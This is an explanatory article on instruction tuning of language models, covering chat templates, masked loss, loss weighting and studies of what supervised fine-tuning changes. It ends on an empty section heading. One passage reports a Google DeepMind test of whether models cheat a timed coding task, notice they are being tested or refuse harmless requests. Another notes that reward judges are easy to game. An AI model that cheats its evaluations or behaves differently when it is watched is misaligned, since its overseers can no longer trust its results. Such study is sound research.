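# Instruction tuning of language models and what each kind of training example contributes

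## How instruction tuning works

Instruction tuning is a stage of training that turns a language model from a program that continues text into one that answers requests. Developers start with a base model, which has been pretrained on large amounts of text but not trained to act as an assistant. They train it further on example requests, each paired with a good answer. This is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce the given answers token by token. The mix is the full set of examples, described by its sources and how much developers take from each.

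*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) traces the standard recipe to models like OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how, as part of building InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3, its large model at the time, on answers collected from hired labelers. This stage uses far less data than the training before it. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, used 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in an intermediate phase, and 45 billion, under 1% of the total, in all later training, including supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

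### What a base model does with a request

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce text, software picks a token from those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next in a document. This procedure does not mark any text as a request that needs a reply.

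In ordinary documents, a question is often followed by its answer, but it may also appear in a list of questions. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives this as a reason a base model may respond to a question with more questions. A well-known example appears in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 produced similar requests about gravity, relativity and the big bang, while InstructGPT began to tell the story of the landing.

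Newer base models still sometimes continue a prompt instead of answering it. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reproduces their output on a prompt that asks for a creative solution to the troubles of Clara, an overworked pre-med student. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B added another question about what Clara should do. Gemma 3 12B added a note on grading, with partial credit for good ideas. Both are sensible continuations if the text is an exam paper. Base models often produced no output when a coding prompt ended with the mark that closes a code block, probably because such a document looks finished.

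Even without instruction tuning, a base model may be able to answer requests. Microsoft's phi-1.5, presented in *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), could carry out simple instructions without it, though it typically could not stop at the right place. Its developers tentatively attributed this ability to the exercises and answers in its synthetic textbooks. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, added instruction data and worked reasoning to midtraining, the intermediate phase mentioned above. They found that the resulting base model scored higher on every group of tests than one trained on an equal amount of data without them. Such a base model has already seen many requests with answers, though not yet in chat format.

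### One example on its way through training

Here is an invented example with three messages. In the system message, the operator of a service tells the model to give short answers to cooking questions. In the user message, a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. The assistant message is the answer the model should learn to give, which is about six minutes in boiling water.

A model accepts only a single sequence of tokens, so software joins the messages with a chat template, which puts a marker and the name of the role before each message and another marker after it. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) shows a template of this form from Qwen3, a family of open Chinese models. When someone uses the tuned model, the software builds the same sequence up to the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model is still continuing text from there, but training has made an answer the likely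 continuation.

The template in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) adds a fourth role, the developer, whose message declares the tools the model may call. Small variations in a template's wording or spacing seem to matter a little. When Lambert and colleagues trained a model on the same data mix with each of five templates, its average score ranged from 51.6 to 53.0.

The markers themselves can also cause trouble. They are usually special tokens, single vocabulary entries that do not occur in ordinary text, so a base model has not been trained on them. When Ettinger and colleagues included them in mid-training, the base model began to emit them, which broke the automatic reading of its answers. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. Writing the same template in ordinary characters lowered the score by only about three points. Ettinger and colleagues left the special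 tokens for SFT. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes introducing special tokens in mid-training, where the larger of its two models became unstable. The remedy was to start each marker from the average of the vocabulary pieces that spell its name, then run 100 training steps with most of the network frozen.

### The masked loss

During training the model reads the whole sequence and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the next token given the real tokens before it. Its own guesses never enter the sequence. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the answer tokens:

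$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t \in A} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ are the tokens of the joined sequence, including the markers, $A$ is the set of positions that belong to the answer, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, that token adds 0.11 to the loss, and if it gives a probability of 0.01, the token adds 4.6. The training algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

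Tokens outside $A$ are masked, meaning they add nothing to the loss. In the egg example, the system message and the question are masked, but they still affect the loss because the probability of every answer token depends on them. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), the report on the first Tülu models, describes computing the loss on everything between the template's assistant marker and the next user marker. This includes whatever ends the answer, so the model also learns to stop. In longer conversations, developers may compute the loss on every assistant message or only on the last, as in one of the two variants in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026).

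*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual argument for masking prompts, which is that the model should learn to respond, and that loss on prompts wastes training signal and may lead the model to memorise them. Masking is a sound default, but it doesn't always give the best results. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, varied the weight on prompt tokens between zero and one. When the training answers were short, small weights of 0.01 to 0.5 gave better results on multiple-choice and short-answer tests, and weights near 1 did better on tests that require long output. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) likewise treats the masked loss as one setting among many, with weight 0 on the prompt and 1 on the answer, and argues that ignoring prompts may leave a model worse at understanding unfamiliar ones. Large training recipes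 have mostly kept the mask. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, describe one from Amazon with 44.5 billion tokens of SFT data, of which 27.0 billion count towards the loss.

In their training curve, the average loss per answer token fell from 0.84 to 0.42 over the first pass through the data, which corresponds to raising the typical probability of the correct token from about 43% to about 66%. Two further passes lowered the loss to 0.34 but produced no measurable gain on held-out tests, where scores had levelled off during the first pass.

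### Five kinds of example

The formula is the same whether the answer is a refusal, a proof or a pirate's monologue. The model is trained to reproduce the answer's tokens, so what each kind of example teaches depends on its content and on how many there are. Most training mixes are made up of five kinds, illustrated below with invented examples.

| Kind | Specimen |
|---|---|
| General example: an everyday or broadly sampled request, not chosen to teach one skill | A user asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. The answer explains in a few sentences what cold does to starch. |
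| Task-specific example: chosen to teach one skill, such as mathematics, code or obeying format constraints | A problem asks how long a 90-litre tank takes to fill at 12 litres a minute. The answer sets out the division and ends with 7.5 minutes. |
| Multi-turn example: a conversation with several user and assistant messages | A user gets a three-day plan for Lisbon, then mentions that one traveller uses a wheelchair. The second answer changes the steep walks and keeps the rest. |
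| Safety example: a harmful or borderline request with the answer the developer wants | A user asks how to get into a neighbour's email account. The answer declines and offers help with securing the user's own. |
| Role-play example: the model speaks as a given character | The system message sets the part of a lighthouse keeper in 1890. Asked about the weather, the keeper grumbles about fog. |

The kinds of training example overlap. A conversation with a mathematics tutor is both task-specific and multi-turn, and a request for harmful advice can occur within a role-play. Alongside safety examples, developers often include contrastive benign examples, which give helpful answers to harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to kill a process on a computer. To get varied exercises, Lambert and colleagues told a model to imagine particular people, such as a machine learning researcher,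 and write problems from their perspectives. These persona-generated prompts are not role-play examples, because the answers are plain mathematics or code and don't involve playing a character.

The answers come from human writers, from logs of conversations in which real users wrote the requests and a chatbot wrote the replies, and from teacher models, which write answers for the new model to learn. For a mix that included general chat, mathematics, code and safety, Lambert and colleagues generally kept existing answers by humans or leading models, had OpenAI's GPT-4o replace those from weaker models, and wrote a few by hand. Later mixes rely more on teacher models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

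### Counting tokens or counting examples

The formula above covers one example. Training handles examples in batches, and developers have to decide how to combine their losses. Suppose a batch holds $N$ examples, and example $i$ has $n_i$ answer tokens with a summed loss of $\ell_i$. Two ways of averaging are common:

$$L_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i}{\sum_i n_i} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{example}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\ell_i}{n_i}$$

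Token weighting gives every answer token the same weight, so long answers count for more than short ones. Under example weighting, all examples count equally, so a token in a short answer has more weight than a token in a long one.

In a mix of 100 refusals of 40 tokens each and 100 mathematics answers of 800 tokens each, refusals are half of the examples but only 4,000 of the 84,000 answer tokens. They therefore carry about 4.8% of the weight in training under token weighting and 50% under example weighting, which counts each refusal token twenty times as much as a mathematics token. Influence also depends on what the model has already learned, because a token it already predicts with confidence changes it little at any weight. Still, a tenfold difference in weight is large enough to change what the model learns from the same examples.

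Developers can make this choice without noticing. Early in their work on Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues saw that models trained with their own code did worse than models trained with other software. They traced most of the gap to a widespread fault in how a standard code library averaged the loss. A full batch often does not fit in a graphics processor's memory, so the software feeds it through in pieces and adds up the resulting adjustments, a technique that engineers call gradient accumulation. With two examples in one piece, the library computed

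$$\frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2}{n_1 + n_2},$$

which is token weighting. With the same two examples in separate pieces, it averaged each piece first and then took the mean of the averages,

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\ell_1}{n_1} + \frac{\ell_2}{n_2}\right),$$

which is example weighting. A setting that was supposed only to save memory had changed the training objective.

Suppose a 40-token refusal has an average loss of 1.5 per token, for a sum of 60, and an 800-token mathematics answer has an average loss of 0.5, for a sum of 400. If the two are processed together, the loss is 460/840, or 0.55, and the refusal accounts for 13% of it. If they are processed separately and their two averages are then averaged, the loss is 1.0, and the refusal accounts for 75%. Splitting a batch across several processors causes a similar problem. Lambert and colleagues solved it by summing the token losses without dividing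 and adjusting the learning rate, the size of each training step, to suit. Every token then has the same weight however the batch is split, and this generally gave better models on their early data mixes.

Weighting every token equally also causes a problem when answers differ greatly in length, because long answers dominate the loss. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that a single stage of SFT made NVIDIA's model markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output. The developers now train with token weighting first, to build up reasoning, and then switch to example weighting. This restored the lost performance and preserved the reasoning. Refusals are also short outputs, though the report does not discuss them separately.

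Published descriptions of a mix can mislead because a category's share depends on whether one counts examples or answer tokens. In the Rufus-Air mix, general tool use makes up 39.6% of examples but 14.2% of answer tokens, while mathematics makes up 12.7% of examples and 29.4% of answer tokens. The effect of a mix described as "10% safety data" is hard to judge without knowing the unit and the averaging rule.

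### The stages after SFT

SFT can only show a model what to write, and two further kinds of training usually follow it. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other. Its most common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training reinforces those that receive a high reward. The reward may come from a program that checks a mathematical result or runs code against tests, or from another model that judges the answer's quality.

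A model can learn things from the contrast between good and poor answers that it doesn't learn by imitating good ones. Ettinger and colleagues further trained an SFT model on answers by Qwen3 32B, and its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they paired the same answers with poor ones from a much smaller model and applied DPO, the score rose to 72.9. Preference training can also fix problems that SFT causes. In *Jais 3* (2026), a family of Arabic-centred models, SFT left the models prone to repeating themselves in loops, and a short round of preference training cut the rate of looping from 13.8% to 1.2%.

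Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both run SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues explain that SFT goes first because reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes, so the model must already succeed sometimes, in a format that the checking program can read. Their pipeline uses preference-based rewards last because a judge of open-ended quality is the easiest kind of reward to game.

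The stages after SFT change scores substantially, and sometimes lower them. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct scored 74.4 after SFT, 86.6 after DPO, and 93.4 after reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, its safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9, then rose to 89.5. To learn what a kind of SFT example contributes, researchers therefore have to compare models right after SFT or hold the later stages fixed.

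## What instruction tuning changes in a model's behaviour

A base model that reads the line "Which river runs through Budapest?" may continue with another quiz question. After instruction tuning, the same model replies that the Danube does. At least four changes could explain the difference, and they can occur together. Training may have made the model treat the line as a question to answer. It may have changed format and style, so that the model writes a full sentence in a helpful tone and then stops. It may have improved access to existing knowledge, if the base model could already name the right river under other prompts. Or it may have added knowledge or skill that the base model lacked.

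If tuning mainly affects how a model recognises requests and words its replies, a small number of examples should be enough, and a good prompt should get similar behaviour from a base model. If tuning adds a skill, scores on it should keep rising as developers add more examples.

### InstructGPT and LIMA

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, reports an early measurement of the total effect of instruction tuning. OpenAI first applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to GPT-3 at three sizes, using about 13,000 prompts. Some came from users of its service and others from a team of about 40 contractors, who also wrote the answers. OpenAI then used the contractors' rankings of model outputs for reinforcement learning. When the contractors judged outputs on prompts from customers who had not contributed training data, they rated plain GPT-3 lowest.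 Adding a few worked examples to its prompt improved the outputs considerably, SFT improved them more, and reinforcement learning after SFT improved them further.

The contractors preferred the final 175-billion-parameter model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with the worked examples in 71%. A prompt alone therefore made up part of the difference, though two OpenAI researchers had spent only an hour each looking for good prompts. The contractors also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model is very unlikely to have held more knowledge, so its advantage must have come mostly from how it responded. These percentages are for models trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning, and SFT accounts for only part of them.

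In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied how little data is enough for instruction tuning. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, LLaMA, on 1,000 examples containing about 750,000 tokens, without reinforcement learning. They selected 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for creative writing, wrote 200 in a uniform, helpful tone, and took the other 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

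Crowd workers then compared the model, also called LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58% and DaVinci003's in 65%. OpenAI had trained DaVinci003 with reinforcement learning. The workers also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues read 50 of LIMA's answers closely and rated half excellent, while six failed to do what the prompt asked. Training a smaller model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve its helpfulness, as graded by ChatGPT, but filtering the examples for quality raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

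The superficial alignment hypothesis, which comes from these results, is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, here meaning training to act as an assistant, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Pretraining text includes exam papers, forum arguments and manuals, and a base model can continue any of them. On this view, tuning selects the kind of text in which one person asks and another helpfully answers. Zhou and colleagues inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough.

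LIMA's success fits the hypothesis but can't establish it, because the main evidence is that people liked its answers to open-ended prompts, where style matters a lot and errors may be hard to spot.

### Token probabilities before and after tuning

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence. They had a tuned model write an answer, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and noted where the tuned model's next token ranked in the base model's probabilities.

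The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version had the same most probable token at 77.7% of positions, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Across three pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model's token fell outside the base model's top three at only 5% to 7% of positions. Two of the tuned models were trained with SFT alone. The tokens that shifted most were words such as "However", "Here" and "cannot", along with thanks, apologies and safety warnings. Words that carried facts mostly did not shift. In one example, the key word of the answer, "Chihuahua", was already the base model's top prediction. Differences were largest near the start of an answer and shrank as it went on.

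This is good evidence that tuned models take most of their facts from pretraining, but weaker evidence about how much tuning matters. At a rate of 6%, a 200-token answer contains 12 shifted tokens, and a single "cannot" near the start can turn help into a refusal. The method also has the base model continue from words the tuned model has already written, which steers it towards the same answer.

Lin and colleagues therefore also tested base models with a prompt that described the assistant and gave three example exchanges in its style. When responses to 1,000 instructions were graded for qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and depth, base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B with this prompt matched or beat their official tuned versions. For broad chat, then, a prompt could supply most of what training did. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) compares token choices in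 a similar way for models trained to work through long problems, and argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than the earlier findings suggested.

### Following instructions without instruction data

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on answers without the instructions. They used LIMA's examples, including 30 conversations that Zhou and colleagues had added later, but replaced every request with an empty string. In another experiment, they kept the requests but limited the answers to a single narrow task, such as writing poems from their titles.

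An AI judge compared each resulting model with the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA's data. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

| Training data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Answers without requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
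| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on answers alone nearly matched ordinary tuning, so the base models must already have had some way to connect requests with answers. Hewitt and colleagues checked this by measuring how often a model gives a higher probability to a request's real answer than to the answer to a different request. Base Llama 2 did so for 80.4% of pairs, and the instruction-tuned version for 77.4%. However, a base model gives other kinds of text, such as a further question, a higher probability than either answer.

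More surprisingly, models trained on a narrow task can also follow other kinds of instructions. A model trained only on poems writes poems when asked for something similar, but gives a recipe when asked for one. Chess is the exception, perhaps because a list of moves has little in common with an answer in words.

A modest effect did not even require training. Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules by hand to adjust the base model's token probabilities. One makes the end of the text gradually more likely, another penalises repetition, and the third raises or lowers the scores of 15 tokens, such as "I" and "should", by fixed amounts. With these rules, none of which depends on the request, Llama 2 won 24.4% of comparisons.

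Llama 2's pretraining data may have included instruction data, so Hewitt and colleagues also tested OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included any, and the results were similar. Win rates in the twenties still mean that ordinary tuning gave the better answer about three times in four. The experiments show that a base model needs very little to start answering requests, but they don't show that this is enough for it to answer them well.

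### Skills that keep improving

More training data improves some abilities more than others. Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*, trained LLaMA models of 7 to 33 billion parameters on growing shares of three datasets. General chat ability appeared with about 1,000 examples and improved only slowly after that, which is broadly consistent with LIMA. Mathematics performance kept improving with more data at every model size. Coding performance was erratic in the smaller models but rose steadily in the largest.

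Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found the same kind of growth in newer base models. They trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy roughly followed a power law:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is accuracy on the task, $D$ is the number of training examples and $b$ is a constant fitted to each curve. For example, if $b$ were 5, each doubling of the data would raise accuracy by about 15% of its previous value.

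They then sorted the wrong answers by type. With 100 examples, Llama 3 8B had largely learned the required format, a chain of smaller questions ending in a final answer. It kept making fewer reasoning errors as the training set grew to 1,000 examples and beyond. Someone who glanced at the model's output after 100 examples could easily have concluded that it needed no more training.

Raghavendra and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version answered 14.7% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems correctly, and the mathematics version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it chose the LIMA version in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics version in 0.24%. The judge evidently favoured a conversational style. This weakens the case for the hypothesis because the LIMA and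 Hewitt results both rest on preferences, although their prompts were mostly less technical.

Human judges can also overrate a model that copies the style of a better one. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. When asked to compare two learning algorithms, the best model copied ChatGPT's layout, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got the content wrong.

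Imitation did work when the data matched the task. Gudibande and colleagues trained imitation models on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had generated to resemble a test of factual questions. The models improved sharply on that test and approached ChatGPT's accuracy. Because the training pairs were meant to differ from the test questions, much of the gain probably came from the models getting better at recalling facts the base model had already learned. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that to match ChatGPT on all kinds of tasks, developers would need either a far larger and more varied set of answers or a better base model. Developers have since pursued both, for example in the reasoning version of Olmo 3.

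### New skill or easier access

Rising scores don't settle whether tuning adds a skill or makes an existing one easier to use, and the hypothesis as Zhou and colleagues worded it offers no way to tell. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* proposes to measure how much information someone has to add to a model to reach a given score:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

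The complexity $C$ of reaching score $\delta$ on task $T$ is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches it with access to the model's parameters $\theta$. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or a small set of additional parameters, all compressed. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need only a short program given a pretrained model, but would need a very long one without it. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so experiments can only show that a program of a certain length is enough.

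Such programs can be very short. On GSM8K, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without a program. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. Half a kilobyte is too little to teach a model arithmetic, so the base model must already have had this ability. The ability did not come from the instruction data that the developers added during midtraining, because the study used a checkpoint from before that phase. A 151-kilobyte program raised the score to 78.4%, and much longer programs added little.

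This answers part of Raghavendra and colleagues' objection. A model that needs very few examples to reach a good score may still need many more to reach its best, and the measure distinguishes these cases by stating the target score explicitly. It does not specify how short a program must be for the change to count as superficial.

In these experiments, full post-training (all the stages after pretraining) made good performance much easier to reach and also raised the best score. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, whereas programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the post-trained version. For SmolLM3, a smaller open model, the best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on a test of obeying format constraints. This increase looks more like new skill than easier access to existing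 skill, although the post-training data included the training sets for both tests, which could account for some of the gain.

### Unfamiliar facts and hallucination

Facts allow a cleaner test than skills because researchers can check whether a base model can produce a particular fact at all. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did this with Google's PaLM 2-S base model. They asked it each question with ten different prompts, collected 17 answers per prompt, and classed the fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and measured accuracy on separate questions. The model had to answer those from what it already knew, so they treated a fall in accuracy as a sign of hallucination, the confident statement of false information.

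The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones, and the unknown ones had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned everything in the training set, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped. A simple formula fits the results well:

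$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts the model has learned so far, each as a fraction of the whole training set. For a training set that is half known and half unknown facts, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 40.6% when the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones. Once it has learned the unknown facts too, the predicted accuracy falls to 36.4%, slightly below the starting value.

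Training on unknown facts also weakened recall of facts the base model had known reliably. Gekhman and colleagues trained one model only on unknown facts and tested it on questions that the base model had consistently answered correctly. It got 95.6% of them right after a few passes through the training data, but 55.8% after 50. The most useful training facts were those the base model sometimes got right. A model trained on them scored 43.6% overall, compared with 40.5% for one trained only on facts the base model always got right. These results suggest that tuning can improve access to uncertain knowledge, and that developers can avoid most of the harm by stopping early or removing unknown facts.

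It is less clear why learning one fact should cause a model to get others wrong. A common conjecture is that a model trained to state things it has no basis for learns to do so in general. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes experiments that suggest a more mechanical cause. After a model had learned new facts, it assigned higher probability to the names in the answers to those facts, even in unrelated contexts.

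SFT can still add facts. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote up 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. They trained two versions of the model on these events, the base model and one already tuned on multi-step questions. The base model then answered 65% of direct questions about the events correctly, and the tuned model 81%. On questions that required a further step, such as naming the father of a singer in the news, the base model scored 37% and the tuned model 55%.

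Raghavendra and colleagues took this as evidence that training in reasoning helps a model absorb new facts, but the tuned model was ahead before either model saw the events. It already answered 32% of the direct questions and 27% of the harder ones, against 8% and 12% for the base model. After training on the events, it gained less than the base model on direct questions. Its advantage was clearer when the researchers put the event in the prompt instead of training on it. The tuned model then answered 71% of the harder questions, and the base model answered 34%.

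On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% of cases compared with 41%). Tuning can make a model more faithful to a text in its prompt, but training on unfamiliar facts makes it less reliable when it answers from memory.

### How much survives later training

In Olmo 3.1, the training stages after SFT raised the mathematics score considerably but changed the safety score much less. Later stages could in principle still undo what a model learned during SFT.

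Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a broader safety comparison. They applied Gemini's own SFT mix to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the production versions, which had been through every stage of training. The team put the models in ethical dilemmas and recorded how often they made the wrong choice and how often they appeared to realise they were being tested. The team also counted unsafe answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless requests that looked harmful. In a coding test, the models had to speed up a program timed by a fixed script, which gave them an opportunity to cheat. The team also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users and had other models check the responses for various behaviours.

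The SFT-only and production models behaved very similarly across these tests, although the team had expected them to differ. The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour seems to come from pretraining and SFT together. They warn that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

The team also says that many of the behaviours flagged in the user prompts were probably false alarms, which can hide real differences. And if a model that had been through reinforcement learning wrote some of the SFT answers, Gemini could have picked up that model's behaviours through SFT. So the comparison shows which stage of Gemini's training introduces a behaviour, but the behaviour may have first arisen elsewhere.

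## What open training mixes contain, and tests that add or remove one part

Google DeepMind traced much of Gemini's behaviour to SFT, but Google has not published the SFT data mix, so outsiders can't tell which examples are responsible. The Allen Institute for AI has published the SFT data for two model families, Tülu 3 in November 2024 and Olmo 3 in November 2025. Its researchers also ran ablations, in which they changed one part of the mix, retrained a model and compared scores.

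### Two mixes by category

Olmo 3 has a reasoning version, which works through a problem at length before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. The table compares the prompt counts that Lambert and colleagues list for the Tülu 3 mix with those that Ettinger and colleagues list for the Olmo 3 Instruct mix.

| Category | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 (35.6%) | 269,937 (12.5%) |
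| Code | 142,275 (15.1%) | 328,614 (15.3%) |
| General chat | 116,872 (12.4%) | 309,607 (14.4%) |
| Safety and non-compliance | 110,983 (11.8%) | 110,295 (5.1%) |
| Knowledge, science and classic language tasks | 104,982 (11.2%) | 198,806 (9.2%) |
| Languages other than English | 100,000 (10.6%) | 99,987 (4.6%) |
| Precise instruction following | 29,980 (3.2%) | 136,833 (6.4%) |
| Logic puzzles and other checkable reasoning | none listed | 470,454 (21.9%) |
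| Tool use | none listed | 227,579 (10.6%) |
| Total | 939,344 | 2,152,112 |

Most of the general chat comes from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. Tülu 3 uses 100,000 of these, all with answers by GPT-4. About two thirds of Tülu 3's mathematics prompts are persona-generated, and GPT-4o wrote both the problems and the solutions. Olmo 3 Instruct has less mathematics but adds reasoning problems whose answers a program can check, and conversations in which the model calls tools such as a search engine.

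The two projects use the same three collections of safety data in nearly the same amounts, and the share fell from 11.8% to 5.1% only because the rest of the mix grew. The category includes harmful requests and others that a model should not simply carry out, such as questions with essential information missing. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), who trained their own models on the Olmo 3 mix in *Alignment Pretraining*, point out that the mix's safety examples mainly concern misuse, such as requests for toxic content, and not deception or power-seeking by the model itself.

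Neither mix has a category for role-play, and Tülu 3 has few long conversations. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) found that 95% of Tülu 3's examples contain a single request and answer. Olmo 3's purpose-built multi-turn chats enter training only later, as preference data.

Other developers choose very different proportions. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on a family of Portuguese models, describes a mix that is 80% general instruction following, 3% mathematics and 0.3% code. These shares count tokens rather than prompts, but the emphasis is clearly different.

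### How the developers chose the data

Lambert and colleagues began with a model trained on the previous Tülu mix and identified the skills where it lagged behind the best models of the time. For each skill, they gathered public datasets and generated new prompts to fill gaps. They then built a separate mix for each skill, choosing the data that gave the best score on that skill and ignoring other scores. The resulting specialist models gave a rough upper limit for a general model's score on each skill.

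Next they combined the specialist mixes and repeatedly trained a model, tested it and adjusted the data by adding examples for weak skills, dropping poorer datasets and cutting down very large ones. Three rounds of additions improved performance. Two later rounds, which removed prompts that overlapped with the tests, lowered it slightly.

If a model has trained on the test questions, a high score may reflect memory instead of skill. To find overlaps, Lambert and colleagues searched for runs of eight tokens that a test question shared with a training prompt. They counted a question as leaked if such runs covered more than half of its tokens. This method can catch a mathematics problem copied with different numbers, but it can miss a paraphrase. When a dataset matched more than 2% of the questions in any test, they removed the whole dataset. They made an exception for tests they had used during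 development, removing only the matching prompts if losing the whole dataset would have hurt the model. The largest of these partial removals cut 11.3% of the examples from NuminaMath-TIR, a mathematics dataset.

Ettinger and colleagues started from existing mixes and tested each candidate category separately. They added up to 100,000 examples from one category to a base of 100,000, trained a model on the result and compared it with a model trained on the base alone. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar design for midtraining, in which half of the data in each test comes from the previous mix and half from the new source.

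In the tests for the reasoning version, Ettinger and colleagues found that almost every dataset helped on at least one of nine benchmarks, so they kept at least part of each. If any gain counts as help, this standard is easy to meet. Assuming independent random errors, a dataset with no effect would beat the base on at least one of the nine benchmarks 511 times in 512.

The Instruct scores also partly reflect earlier training, because Ettinger and colleagues applied the Instruct mix to the reasoning version after its own SFT, instead of to the base model. In a test on an intermediate 7-billion-parameter version, starting from the reasoning model raised the average score from 44.5 to 47.8.

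### Removing one part of the Tülu 3 mix

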